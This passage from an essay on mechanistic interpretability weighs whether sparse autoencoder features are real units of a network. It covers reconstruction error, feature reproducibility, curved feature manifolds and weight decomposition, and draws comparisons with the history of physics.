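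The other measure is how much worse the network's predictions become when researchers replace the activation at one layer with the rebuilt one and let the rest of the network run. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-4 and a dictionary of 16 million directions. On a common scale, where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0% and leaving it alone scores 100%, their dictionary scored 98.2%. Zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale, so Gao and colleagues preferred to compare the result with that of a smaller training run. With the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

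The two measures can disagree because a part of the activation that varies a lot may have little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the activation pattern for a concept into a part closely tied to the words the network might produce and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance. When researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept's pattern, that other concept appeared among the network's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A dictionary could therefore explain over 90% of the variance and still miss most of what affects the answers in such a task.

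### How the residual falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. They fitted the unexplained fraction L to the number of directions n and the number of active features k:

L = e^(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + e^(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 32 active features this becomes 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the 0.20 remains however large the dictionary gets.

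| Directions in the dictionary | Unexplained with 32 active | Unexplained with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 51% | 43% |
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1,048,576 | 36% | 28% |
| 16,777,216 | 30% | 23% |
| Floor | 20% | 18% |

With 32 active features, halving the error above the floor takes a dictionary about 70 times as large. At 16 million directions, the floor already makes up two-thirds of the error.

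Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor on the error and suggested that part of the activation might be unstructured noise. The floor can't be permanent, since a dictionary with one direction for every activation would have no error. It describes only the dictionary sizes they tested, and a very slow decline can look similar over that range. If we cover a circle with directions and approximate each point with one of them, doubling the number of directions halves the spacing and cuts the squared error to a quarter. On a ten-dimensional curved surface, halving the spacing takes 1,024 times as many directions, so doubling their number reduces the squared error by only about 13%.

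Measurements in *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) suggest that curvature plays a part in the error. The paper examined 844 published dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The error was largest in the middle layers, and as dictionaries grew, it fell faster in some layers than in others. The paper estimated each layer's curvature by measuring how far neighbouring activations depart from a flat surface as the neighbourhood widens. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast the error fell.

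Only six layers had dictionaries in enough sizes to estimate an error floor. Within each model, the floor was higher in layers with more curvature and more dimensions. These two properties tend to occur together in real networks, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary each separately. On these surfaces, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size. Dictionaries reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. It is still unknown whether the error in real networks would persist with an infinitely large dictionary.

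A larger dictionary can reduce the residual without finding more features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how a dictionary should divide its directions between common features and rare ones. If each feature is a single direction, a larger dictionary adds the next most common feature. But if a common feature is a curved surface, covering it more finely can reduce the error more than adding a rare feature would. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, a dictionary with 100 million directions found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they trained autoencoders on artificial surfaces whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra directions soon stopped reducing the error.

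The evidence from new settings is mixed. Zaher and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of errors across layers in two collections of English text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) tested a GPT-2 dictionary on other languages. The residual's largest components had a typical size of 4 to 9 on German and French, compared with about 3 on English web text. The same dictionary, trained on layer 8, had an unexplained fraction of 1.38 at layer 10, which is worse than predicting the average activation every time. The failure at layer 10 is less worrying because the dictionary was trained on a different layer, and van der Waals's constants for carbon dioxide don't work for helium either. But the German and French text passes through the layer the dictionary was trained on, so features that the network really uses should describe those activations too.

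### The dark-matter study

Researchers call the part of the activations that a dictionary leaves out its *dark matter*, although Shi and colleagues warn that the term is also used for two other quantities, which measure how incomplete an explanation of the network's behaviour is. The most detailed study of this missing part is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark, 2024), which tests whether it can be predicted from the activation itself.

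Suppose a dictionary has no direction for German, and the German direction is at right angles to all the others. The error on every German text then equals the German part of its activation, and a fixed matrix that keeps only that part predicts the error exactly. But if the encoder's estimate of a dog feature's strength is off by an amount that depends on which other features are present, no fixed matrix can predict all of the error.

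Engels and colleagues used dictionaries for the two Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, used 150,000 to find the best matrix and tested it on the rest. A weighted sum of the activation's numbers accounted for 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. The error vector itself was less predictable, at 15–72% depending on the dictionary and about half in a typical case. They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

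As dictionaries grew in the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the linear error shrank but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, even for individual tokens. The nonlinear error fell somewhat in the other layers examined, although there were fewer dictionaries to compare. Allowing more active features also reduced it. The fitted curve for the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that even a huge dictionary would leave some linear error too. Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

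To explain this, Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three sources:

- features that the dictionary has not yet learned
- a dense part of the activation that no small set of directions can capture
- mistakes that the autoencoder introduces, for example by giving a feature the wrong strength

They suggested that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced mistakes. They tested this by treating a dictionary's own reconstructions as real activations and adding known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense part and the introduced mistakes had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on how the directions in real dictionaries are arranged.

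Other tests also suggested that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. Engels and colleagues took a dictionary whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new autoencoder on each error. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, while the one trained on the linear error left 54%. The features from the nonlinear error were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. This is a modest difference, and both errors still harmed the network's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

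Engels and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder's encoder causes the nonlinear error. They kept the directions fixed and replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best feature strengths. This cut the total unexplained share by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder is unlikely to be the main cause. The error could still come from the learned directions, or from the assumption that a few straight directions are enough.

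### What a structured residual means

If we can predict an error, it has structure that we have not yet explained. The history of the Moon's orbit shows that the explanation need not involve a new kind of thing.

The Moon's orbit is roughly an ellipse, and the Sun's pull makes the ellipse turn by about 3.04 degrees a month. The calculation depends on m, the length of the month as a fraction of the year, which is about 0.0748. In the form that astronomers later gave it, the main part of the result is a series:

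turn per month = 360° × (3m²/4 + 225m³/32 + 4071m⁴/128 + 265493m⁵/2048 + …)

| Terms included | Degrees per month |
|---|---|
| One | 1.51 |
| Two | 2.57 |
| Three | 2.93 |
| Four | 3.04 |

The first term gives only half the observed motion. Although m is small, the coefficients of its powers grow quickly, from 0.75 to 7 to 32 to 130, so the later terms matter. In 1747 Clairaut proposed to account for the rest of the motion by adding a term to the law of gravitation. He withdrew the proposal two years later, after his second-order calculation (arranged differently from this series) had made it unnecessary.

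The regular errors in the predicted orbit of Uranus came from a then-unknown planet, Neptune. Mercury's ellipse turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and physicists explained this only by replacing the theory with general relativity. Regular errors can therefore come from an unfinished calculation, a missing object or a wrong theory, and their regularity alone doesn't reveal which.

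The linear error of a sparse autoencoder shrinks as researchers add directions, much as the error in the Moon's calculated motion shrank as astronomers added terms to the series. But Newton's law fixed every number in that series in advance, so the agreement with observation was a severe test of the law. A larger dictionary has more numbers to fit. One with a million directions for the larger Gemma model contains about 3.8 billion numbers in its directions alone. Fitting that many numbers should reduce the error whether or not the directions are real. Nobody has found a further term that removes the nonlinear error in the middle layers.

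### Corrections since 2024

Researchers have made many corrections to sparse autoencoders. Some improve how the autoencoder finds features, and others change the definition of a feature.

The original penalty makes feature strengths too small, and the top-k design avoids this. JumpReLU sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero, and gated designs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. None of these new activation functions changes the assumption that features are separate, one-dimensional and additive.

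*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several designs on the image model DINOv2 with about 32 active features. The original design missed 7% of the variance and top-k missed 4%. Gao and colleagues investigated the source of such gains by keeping the chosen features fixed and recalculating their strengths. In the original design the strengths rose on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. This closed only part of the gap, so top-k must also choose better features or directions. The correction came from within the method, because the shrinkage can be calculated from the training objective. But it doesn't show that the features are real. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a dictionary can remain ambiguous after its strengths are right.

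In a large dictionary, a direction for elephants may activate in place of a more general animal direction on texts about elephants. Researchers call this absorption. The Matryoshka design trains nested sets of directions, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest set contains only general directions, so these have to remain useful. This relaxes the assumption that all features belong on one flat list.

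The nested design doesn't reduce the residual. On DINOv2 it missed 5%, slightly more than top-k. In Shi and colleagues' benchmark of seven designs, it led on five of eight measures, although its reconstructions ranked only in the middle. Absorption got worse in every other design when the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 directions. Absorption arises because the decomposition favors using few active features, and a single elephant direction uses fewer than an elephant and an animal direction together. The nested design counters this with a new training rule, which makes it more of a patch than the top-k correction.

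**Hierarchical features.** *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. It finds the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left. The features it finds can therefore depend on those it has already found, whereas an ordinary encoder computes all of them at once. On DINOv2 it left 4% unexplained, the same as top-k. Because the method was borrowed and didn't reduce the error, this result is weak evidence about the features either way.

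**Multidimensional features.** Allowing a feature to occupy a plane relaxes the assumption that one number describes it. The dictionaries contained evidence for this correction, since researchers found the circles of weekdays and months by grouping dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways. The correction would remove the error completely for a feature that forms a perfect circle. How much it would help in a real network depends on the features' shapes and how common each shape is, and Michaud and colleagues stress that neither is known. Unlike a better activation function, this correction also changes the basic unit of the decomposition.

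**Interactions between features.** Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, relaxed the assumption that features are additive by adding terms for pairs of features, each proportional to the product of their two strengths. These pair terms are the closest counterpart to the virial expansion, whose first correction also comes from pairs. He also added a linear correction and tested both on a middle layer of a 3-billion-parameter language model.

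Adding these terms to a finished autoencoder reduced its error by 23%, and training everything together reduced it by 41%. But in the first version, 95.5% of the correction was linear. A linear correction adjusts a feature's direction by adding a fixed vector for each unit of the feature's strength, so it leaves additivity intact. Going by the size of the terms, the pairs removed only about 1% of the original error. In the jointly trained version, the linear terms alone reduced the disturbance to the network's predictions by 50.9%, and adding the pairs raised this to 51.9%. Claflin emphasises the pairs because changing them altered the model's choice of words in ways that the linear terms did not. Still, additivity seems to cause little of the error in this layer, unless the interactions take a form that pairs can't capture.

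**Connections between layers.** A dictionary for one layer ignores what other layers hold. Engels and colleagues found that features from the components just before a layer predicted 4% to 14% of the dictionary's nonlinear error, and at most about a tenth of its total error. *ReSAE* (2026) first predicts a later layer from an earlier one, then trains a dictionary only on what the prediction misses. These dictionaries explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved more of the network's performance when researchers replaced several layers at once. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one dictionary for four parts of an image generator, which left 40% unexplained, compared with 49% for separate dictionaries of the same size. This correction has a basis in the networks' structure, because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers have passed on.

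| Correction | Assumption relaxed | Effect on the residual | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New activation functions | None about features | 7% to 4% in an image model | From within |
| Nested dictionaries | Features form a flat list | Slightly larger than with top-k | Mostly a patch |
| Matching pursuit | An encoder can read all features at once | Same as with top-k | Borrowed method |
| Multidimensional features | One number describes a feature | Unknown in real networks | Suggested by groups of directions |
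| Pair terms | Features add up | About 1% of the error | Next term in a series |
| Links between layers | A single layer is enough | 49% to 40% in an image generator; larger in *ReSAE* | Suggested by the network's design |

### Van der Waals or the late Bohr–Sommerfeld programme

The most successful corrections kept linear features, which is one reason to compare them to the ideal gas. Better activation functions, larger dictionaries and adjusted directions all reduced the error without changing what a feature is. Van der Waals likewise kept the ideal gas law's molecules and corrected for their size and attraction. His constants also let physicists predict where the ideal law would fail, and curvature may help predict where dictionaries will. Zaher and colleagues used curvature and the number of dimensions to predict how quickly the error would fall in layers they had left out of the fit.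 The predictions accounted for 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other, more than any prediction based on a layer's depth alone.

An error of 20% does not rule out the comparison, since van der Waals's equation was also inexact. By Luo and Chua's standard, researchers must be able to bound and explain the error of linear features, but it need not be zero.

One argument for the other comparison is that the nonlinear error stayed constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, and hardly changed with a better search for the strengths. Calculations based on electron orbits similarly kept giving the wrong energy for helium. Researchers have also produced many designs that each improve some measures and worsen others, much as physicists tried one new rule after another to explain the anomalous Zeeman effect. Corrections that relax the disputed assumptions have mostly failed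 to reduce the residual, which could mean that the assumptions are nearly right or that researchers have relaxed them in the wrong way.

I find the van der Waals comparison better supported for the linear part of the error than for the rest.

 

The linear part of the error shrinks when researchers extend the dictionary, as it should if features are missing. Evidence of curvature may help explain the nonlinear part, but it also weakens the case for treating many of the dictionary's directions as features. Correcting the ideal gas law for the size of molecules and the attraction between them still leaves a gas made of molecules. But if activations lie on curved surfaces, many of the directions only cover a surface piece by piece, as a hundred directions might cover a circle, and correcting the error means replacing them.

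Researchers could test this by repeating the dark-matter study with dictionaries that allow curved or multidimensional features but have no more parameters than ordinary ones. If the nonlinear error in the middle layers fell, the assumption of straight, separate features would be a likely cause. If the error stayed constant in several unrelated networks, the problem would lie in a more basic assumption, either sparsity or the idea that a list of features can describe each layer.

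## Whether the same features are found by other methods and kept by rival accounts

A dictionary with a small error can still list features that the network does not have. Perrin's case for molecules rested on agreement between methods with unrelated weak points. We can look for similar agreement by changing parts of the method that should make no difference and checking whether we still find the same features.

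### Changing the random seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. If a network has one true set of features, the seed should not affect the result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features, on the same activations from Pythia 160M in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of one dictionary to those of the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it overlapped with its partner by at least 0.7 in both the direction the encoder uses to detect it and the direction the decoder uses to rebuild it.

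Only 42% of the features passed, even though an overlap of 0.7 allows the two directions to lie 45 degrees apart. Such a match would almost never occur by chance, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions typically overlaps with a given direction by only about 0.15.

Agreement was lower still for Llama 3 8B, where two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the feature paired with it in the other dictionary had an overlap of only 0.10.

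Agreement also rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew. Autoencoders trained with the original sparsity penalty agreed more often than top-k ones, so the top-k correction, which reduced the error, made the features less reproducible.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and got a more favourable result. Under a looser rule that ignores the encoder, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features came back nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

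Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting some of the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. They deleted more unstable features to allow for the fact that those are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

The directions of the unstable features differed from run to run, but they lay in roughly the same lower-dimensional subspace of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which they knew the features and had confined them to a few dimensions. The autoencoders found the right subspace but not the right features within it.

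Recurrence across seeds is a weak form of agreement because the runs share their data and assumptions. Perrin could not have made a convincing case for atoms by repeatedly counting gum grains under the same microscope. Failure to recur is stronger evidence against a feature than recurrence is evidence for it.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers also choose how many features a dictionary may contain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size yields a "canonical" set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. The smaller dictionary's error falls if a transferred feature contains new information,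 and rises if the feature repeats information already there, because the sum of the features then counts that information twice.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary was noticeably worse at rebuilding activations where it occurred. But missing features are not a serious objection to the ones already found, just as chemists did not stop believing in oxygen when they discovered argon.

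More troubling, features change as the dictionary grows. In *feature splitting*, a feature from a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, that split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Leask and colleagues also found the reverse, a single feature in a large dictionary that resembled several in a smaller one.

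A second autoencoder, trained on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, had 2,304 directions of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a dictionary of similar size trained directly on GPT-2.

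Something can be real and still have parts, as a carbon dioxide molecule does. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so "Einstein" may be more than a sum of scientist, German and famous person. But Perrin could count molecules because their number did not depend on his microscope. So far, the number of features depends on the size the researcher picks, and these experiments don't show which size matches the network.

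### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by its error and by how easily its features can be described. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these measures distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. For each dictionary, a language model described 100 features and used the descriptions to judge where each feature was active.

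In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks largely overlapped, as did the usual measures of reconstruction. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random input vector, and the descriptions then did little better than chance. An untrained network can apparently yield describable features, as long as each word always has the same input vector.

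The one remaining difference was that features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Most features in the random networks responded to only one word or a few.

This study doesn't show that the features of trained networks are artefacts. A random network passes on information about which word it received, so a feature for a single word may describe that network correctly. But the result does mean that if two teams find similar, readable features in different models, their findings can't be counted as independent confirmation, because both may reflect the structure of the English text that the models received.

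### Testing features by changing them

Interventions offer a more independent check, because researchers label a feature from the text that activates it, without looking at its effect on the output. If the label also predicts what happens when they change the feature, two separate kinds of evidence support it. Anthropic researchers reported many such cases for Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its normal maximum, the model's advice on getting to a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

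Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce this work with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the steering and the surrounding text. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. They concluded that the method is often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

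Their results come from a different model, so they don't show that the Claude results were fragile too. Failure at high strengths is also unsurprising, because an activation at five times its usual maximum is far outside the range that occurred in training. But there is no counterpart of van der Waals's correction for calculating how strongly a feature can be activated before it fails.

The best evidence of agreement comes from a narrower task. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives no character counts, so it must compute the current line's length and whether the next word will fit. In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten tracked the length of the line so far. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65.

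Gurnee and colleagues then studied the same quantity without the dictionary. They averaged the activations at each length from 1 to 150 characters. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve. The classifiers they trained to recognise each length had a typical error of 5 characters.

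The interventions gave consistent results as well. Deleting the six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its other predictions. Replacing the average activation for the true length with the average for another length changed where the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues also designed an illusion for the model. Some of the components that count characters normally attend to the last line break, but in records of changes to computer code they attend to the symbols "@@". Inserting these symbols into ordinary prose disrupted the count, and the model no longer broke the line where it should. This was a real test of the account because Gurnee and colleagues had not used this behaviour to build it.

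T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extended the work to publicly available models and again found features that peak at particular positions. The automatic labels often did not describe the role of these features in counting, which is a reason to distrust labels even when the features are sound.

These methods have different weak points, since the dictionary was built without information about character counts and the classifiers did not use the dictionary. Both methods find the curve, but the evidence that the ten features are separate units is weaker. It is mainly that dictionaries of different sizes divide the curve into very similar stretches, although some of the features also split according to the width of the line.

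### Curves as a possible successor

A curve is a different kind of thing from a set of ten features, so we can ask what would happen to the old features if curves replaced them. Gurnee and colleagues explain why the model needs a curve to store the count, when an amount along one direction would be simpler. A linear readout still accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count.

To detect the end of a line of text, the model has to compare the current count with the line's width. It does this with attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. A head compares two vectors by multiplying them. If the two quantities are points on a circle of radius 1, at angles a and b, their product is cos(a − b), which is largest when the angles match. If they were amounts along a straight line, the product would grow with each of them and would not peak where they are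 equal. The heads in Haiku do something close to the circle case. They rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a small offset, and the match is strongest when the line of text is nearly full.

On this account, each old feature is a stretch of the curve. For most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Gurnee and colleagues regard the curve and the features as valid descriptions of the same thing, but say that the features impose a "complexity tax" by breaking one simple object into many pieces.

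Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turn this into a general model of activations:

**x** = **p**₁ + **p**₂ + … + **p**ₘ

Each **p** is a point on its own curve or surface, which represents one concept, such as colour or temperature. Only a few concepts are present at a time. If the curve is a straight ray from the origin, **p** is a strength times a fixed direction, f**d**. If every concept has a ray, the formula becomes the one that sparse autoencoders use. The linear account is therefore a special case of the curved one, as the ideal gas law is a special case of van der Waals's equation. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a working assumption and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

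Five autoencoder designs compared on Llama 3.1 8B all spread each surface over many partly redundant features, most of which responded to a limited region. Among the features for calendar years, some tracked the final digit and became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. An efficient dictionary would instead cover a surface that spans three dimensions with about three features, all active together.

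Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model to find out which features belong together. In their version, an up arrow stands for an active feature and a down arrow for an inactive one, and a separate coupling for each pair measures how strongly the two occur together or exclude each other. From the couplings, they found groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done with the weekdays, worked less well.

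The curved account would explain why linear features work, since one direction is enough for a nearly straight surface and many can cover a curved one. It would also explain some of their failures. Different seeds can produce different features because a curve can be divided in many ways. Adding a feature can also push an activation off the curve. Suppose two neighbouring features point 60 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, and the activation lies at the first. Adding the second at full strength moves the activation 30 degrees around the circle, but also pushes it out to a distance of √3 (about 1.73) from the centre. Training never produced an activation there, so the network's response may be erratic.

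Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced seed dependence with flat features confined to a few dimensions, so it is not strong evidence for curves. Evidence about the weekdays also conflicts. Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's predictions changed smoothly as they moved an activation from Wednesday to Thursday, but Gupta and colleagues, working with the same model, found that the later layers jump from one day to the next.

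The curves are also idealized. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a perfect helix to a model's character counts. The helix accounted for 69% of the variation between 20 and 150 characters, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. Removing the dimensions that contain the helix had little effect on line breaks in the shorter range.

### Decomposing the weights

Another rival starts from the weights. An activation is a passing result, and the weights do the work of turning one activation into the next. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore divide each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

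W ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the incoming activation lies along one direction, **v**, and adds that amount of another direction, **u**, to the output. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, if **v** is the dog direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3.2, 3.9), the amount is 5.04, so the piece adds 5.04 times **u**.

Infinitely many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a set in which only a few pieces matter on any given input. Switching off any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, must leave the network's output nearly the same. During training, they search for the combination that changes the output most and adjust the pieces to reduce its effect.

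When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method used about 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 mattered for a typical word. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. For example, one became active on words such as "there" and "it", which often come before "is".

The pieces did not split when the method was allowed more of them. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the limit from half to four times the usual number, and the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces each time. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders used nearly all the available features, whether there were 4,000 or 32,000.

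The difference arises because a weight decomposition must still work when unneeded pieces are left on. In an ordinary dictionary, a dog feature can split into one feature per breed because only one of them needs to be active at a time. In a weight decomposition, if several breed pieces respond to the same dog, their contributions add up to several times the right amount and spoil the output.

A count that stays the same when the instrument changes is closer to Perrin's result than anything from sparse autoencoders. But the count comes from one method, and it could still depend on other settings, such as how strongly training favours using few pieces. Removing pieces also changes the output more than intended. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of pieces to remove, the output differed from the original by 0.8 on a standard measure, and after 160 steps by 25.

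Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing the direction that one piece writes so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked as they had predicted, but conventional retraining on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They had also picked a task that looked easy for their method.

The method has been difficult to scale up. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one matrix of Gemma 2 2B. A language model was given five texts, four of which activated the same weight piece, and had to pick out the one that did not. It succeeded 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing, compared with 62% for Cao and colleagues' own method.

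Their method ties each piece of the weights to one activation feature and uses that piece only when the feature is active. They argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, and that the activations show which one the network uses. They demonstrated the method on a model with 8 billion parameters. The method also recovered the main steps by which GPT-2 predicts which of two people a sentence will mention next, which earlier researchers had traced one attention head at a time.

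This version of the weight account keeps the old features as the things that the weights read and write. It can't confirm them independently, because it includes them from the start. A better test would be to find pieces of the weights without using a dictionary, then check whether they read the same directions that a dictionary lists.

The weight account also explains only part of the success of linear features. A piece that reads one direction responds to a single number, which would make that direction important to the network. But Bushnaq and colleagues allow only such pieces, so the method would return single directions even if the network used planes or curves. They could group pieces into larger components afterwards but rarely needed to.

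### Survival or replacement

| | Curved surfaces | Pieces of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What exists | Curves and surfaces, one for each concept | Operations that read one direction and write another |
| What becomes of a linear feature | It stays if the surface is a ray; otherwise it becomes a local piece | It becomes something that an operation reads or writes |
| What remains of the linear account | Contributions add up, and few concepts are present at once | Directions matter, and few operations matter at once |
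| What goes | One number and one fixed direction per feature | The feature as the basic unit |
| Why linear features worked | Directions can describe a straight surface or cover a curved one | Partly explained, because each operation responds to one direction |

We can read this as a case where the idealization survives. The ten character-count features and the curve carry the same information, and researchers can translate one into the other. The curved account keeps the idea that an activation is a sum of a few contributions, and it leaves any feature whose surface is a ray unchanged. Physicists similarly kept molecules after learning that they have shapes and parts. Joshi and colleagues offer some support for this reading by arguing that evidence from a network determines which structure we can reliably recover, but not which entities exist. If several dictionaries fit all the evidence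 equally well, then the finding is the structure they share, and the differences between them are a matter of convention, like the choice of grid for a map.

The same facts also support the reading that the original units have been abandoned. A feature for 35 to 55 characters seemed to be a part of the network, but on the curved account it is one stretch of a longer curve, which another dictionary could have divided elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues therefore want to make geometric objects the basic units of interpretability. Quantum mechanics likewise kept Bohr's energies and whole numbers but abandoned his orbits. In practice, a list of features would count one variable ten times, and a monitor that watches a single feature would lose track of the variable when it moved to the next stretch.

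The right reading may differ between concepts, and the network's own operations can help decide which one fits. In Haiku, the attention heads rotate the whole character-count curve at once. This can be described as one simple step if the unit is the curve, but it takes a long list of interactions if the units are the ten features, so the case for replacement is stronger here. That case may be weaker for the weekdays, because a dictionary with one feature per day would have the right units if the jumps that Gupta and colleagues found are real.
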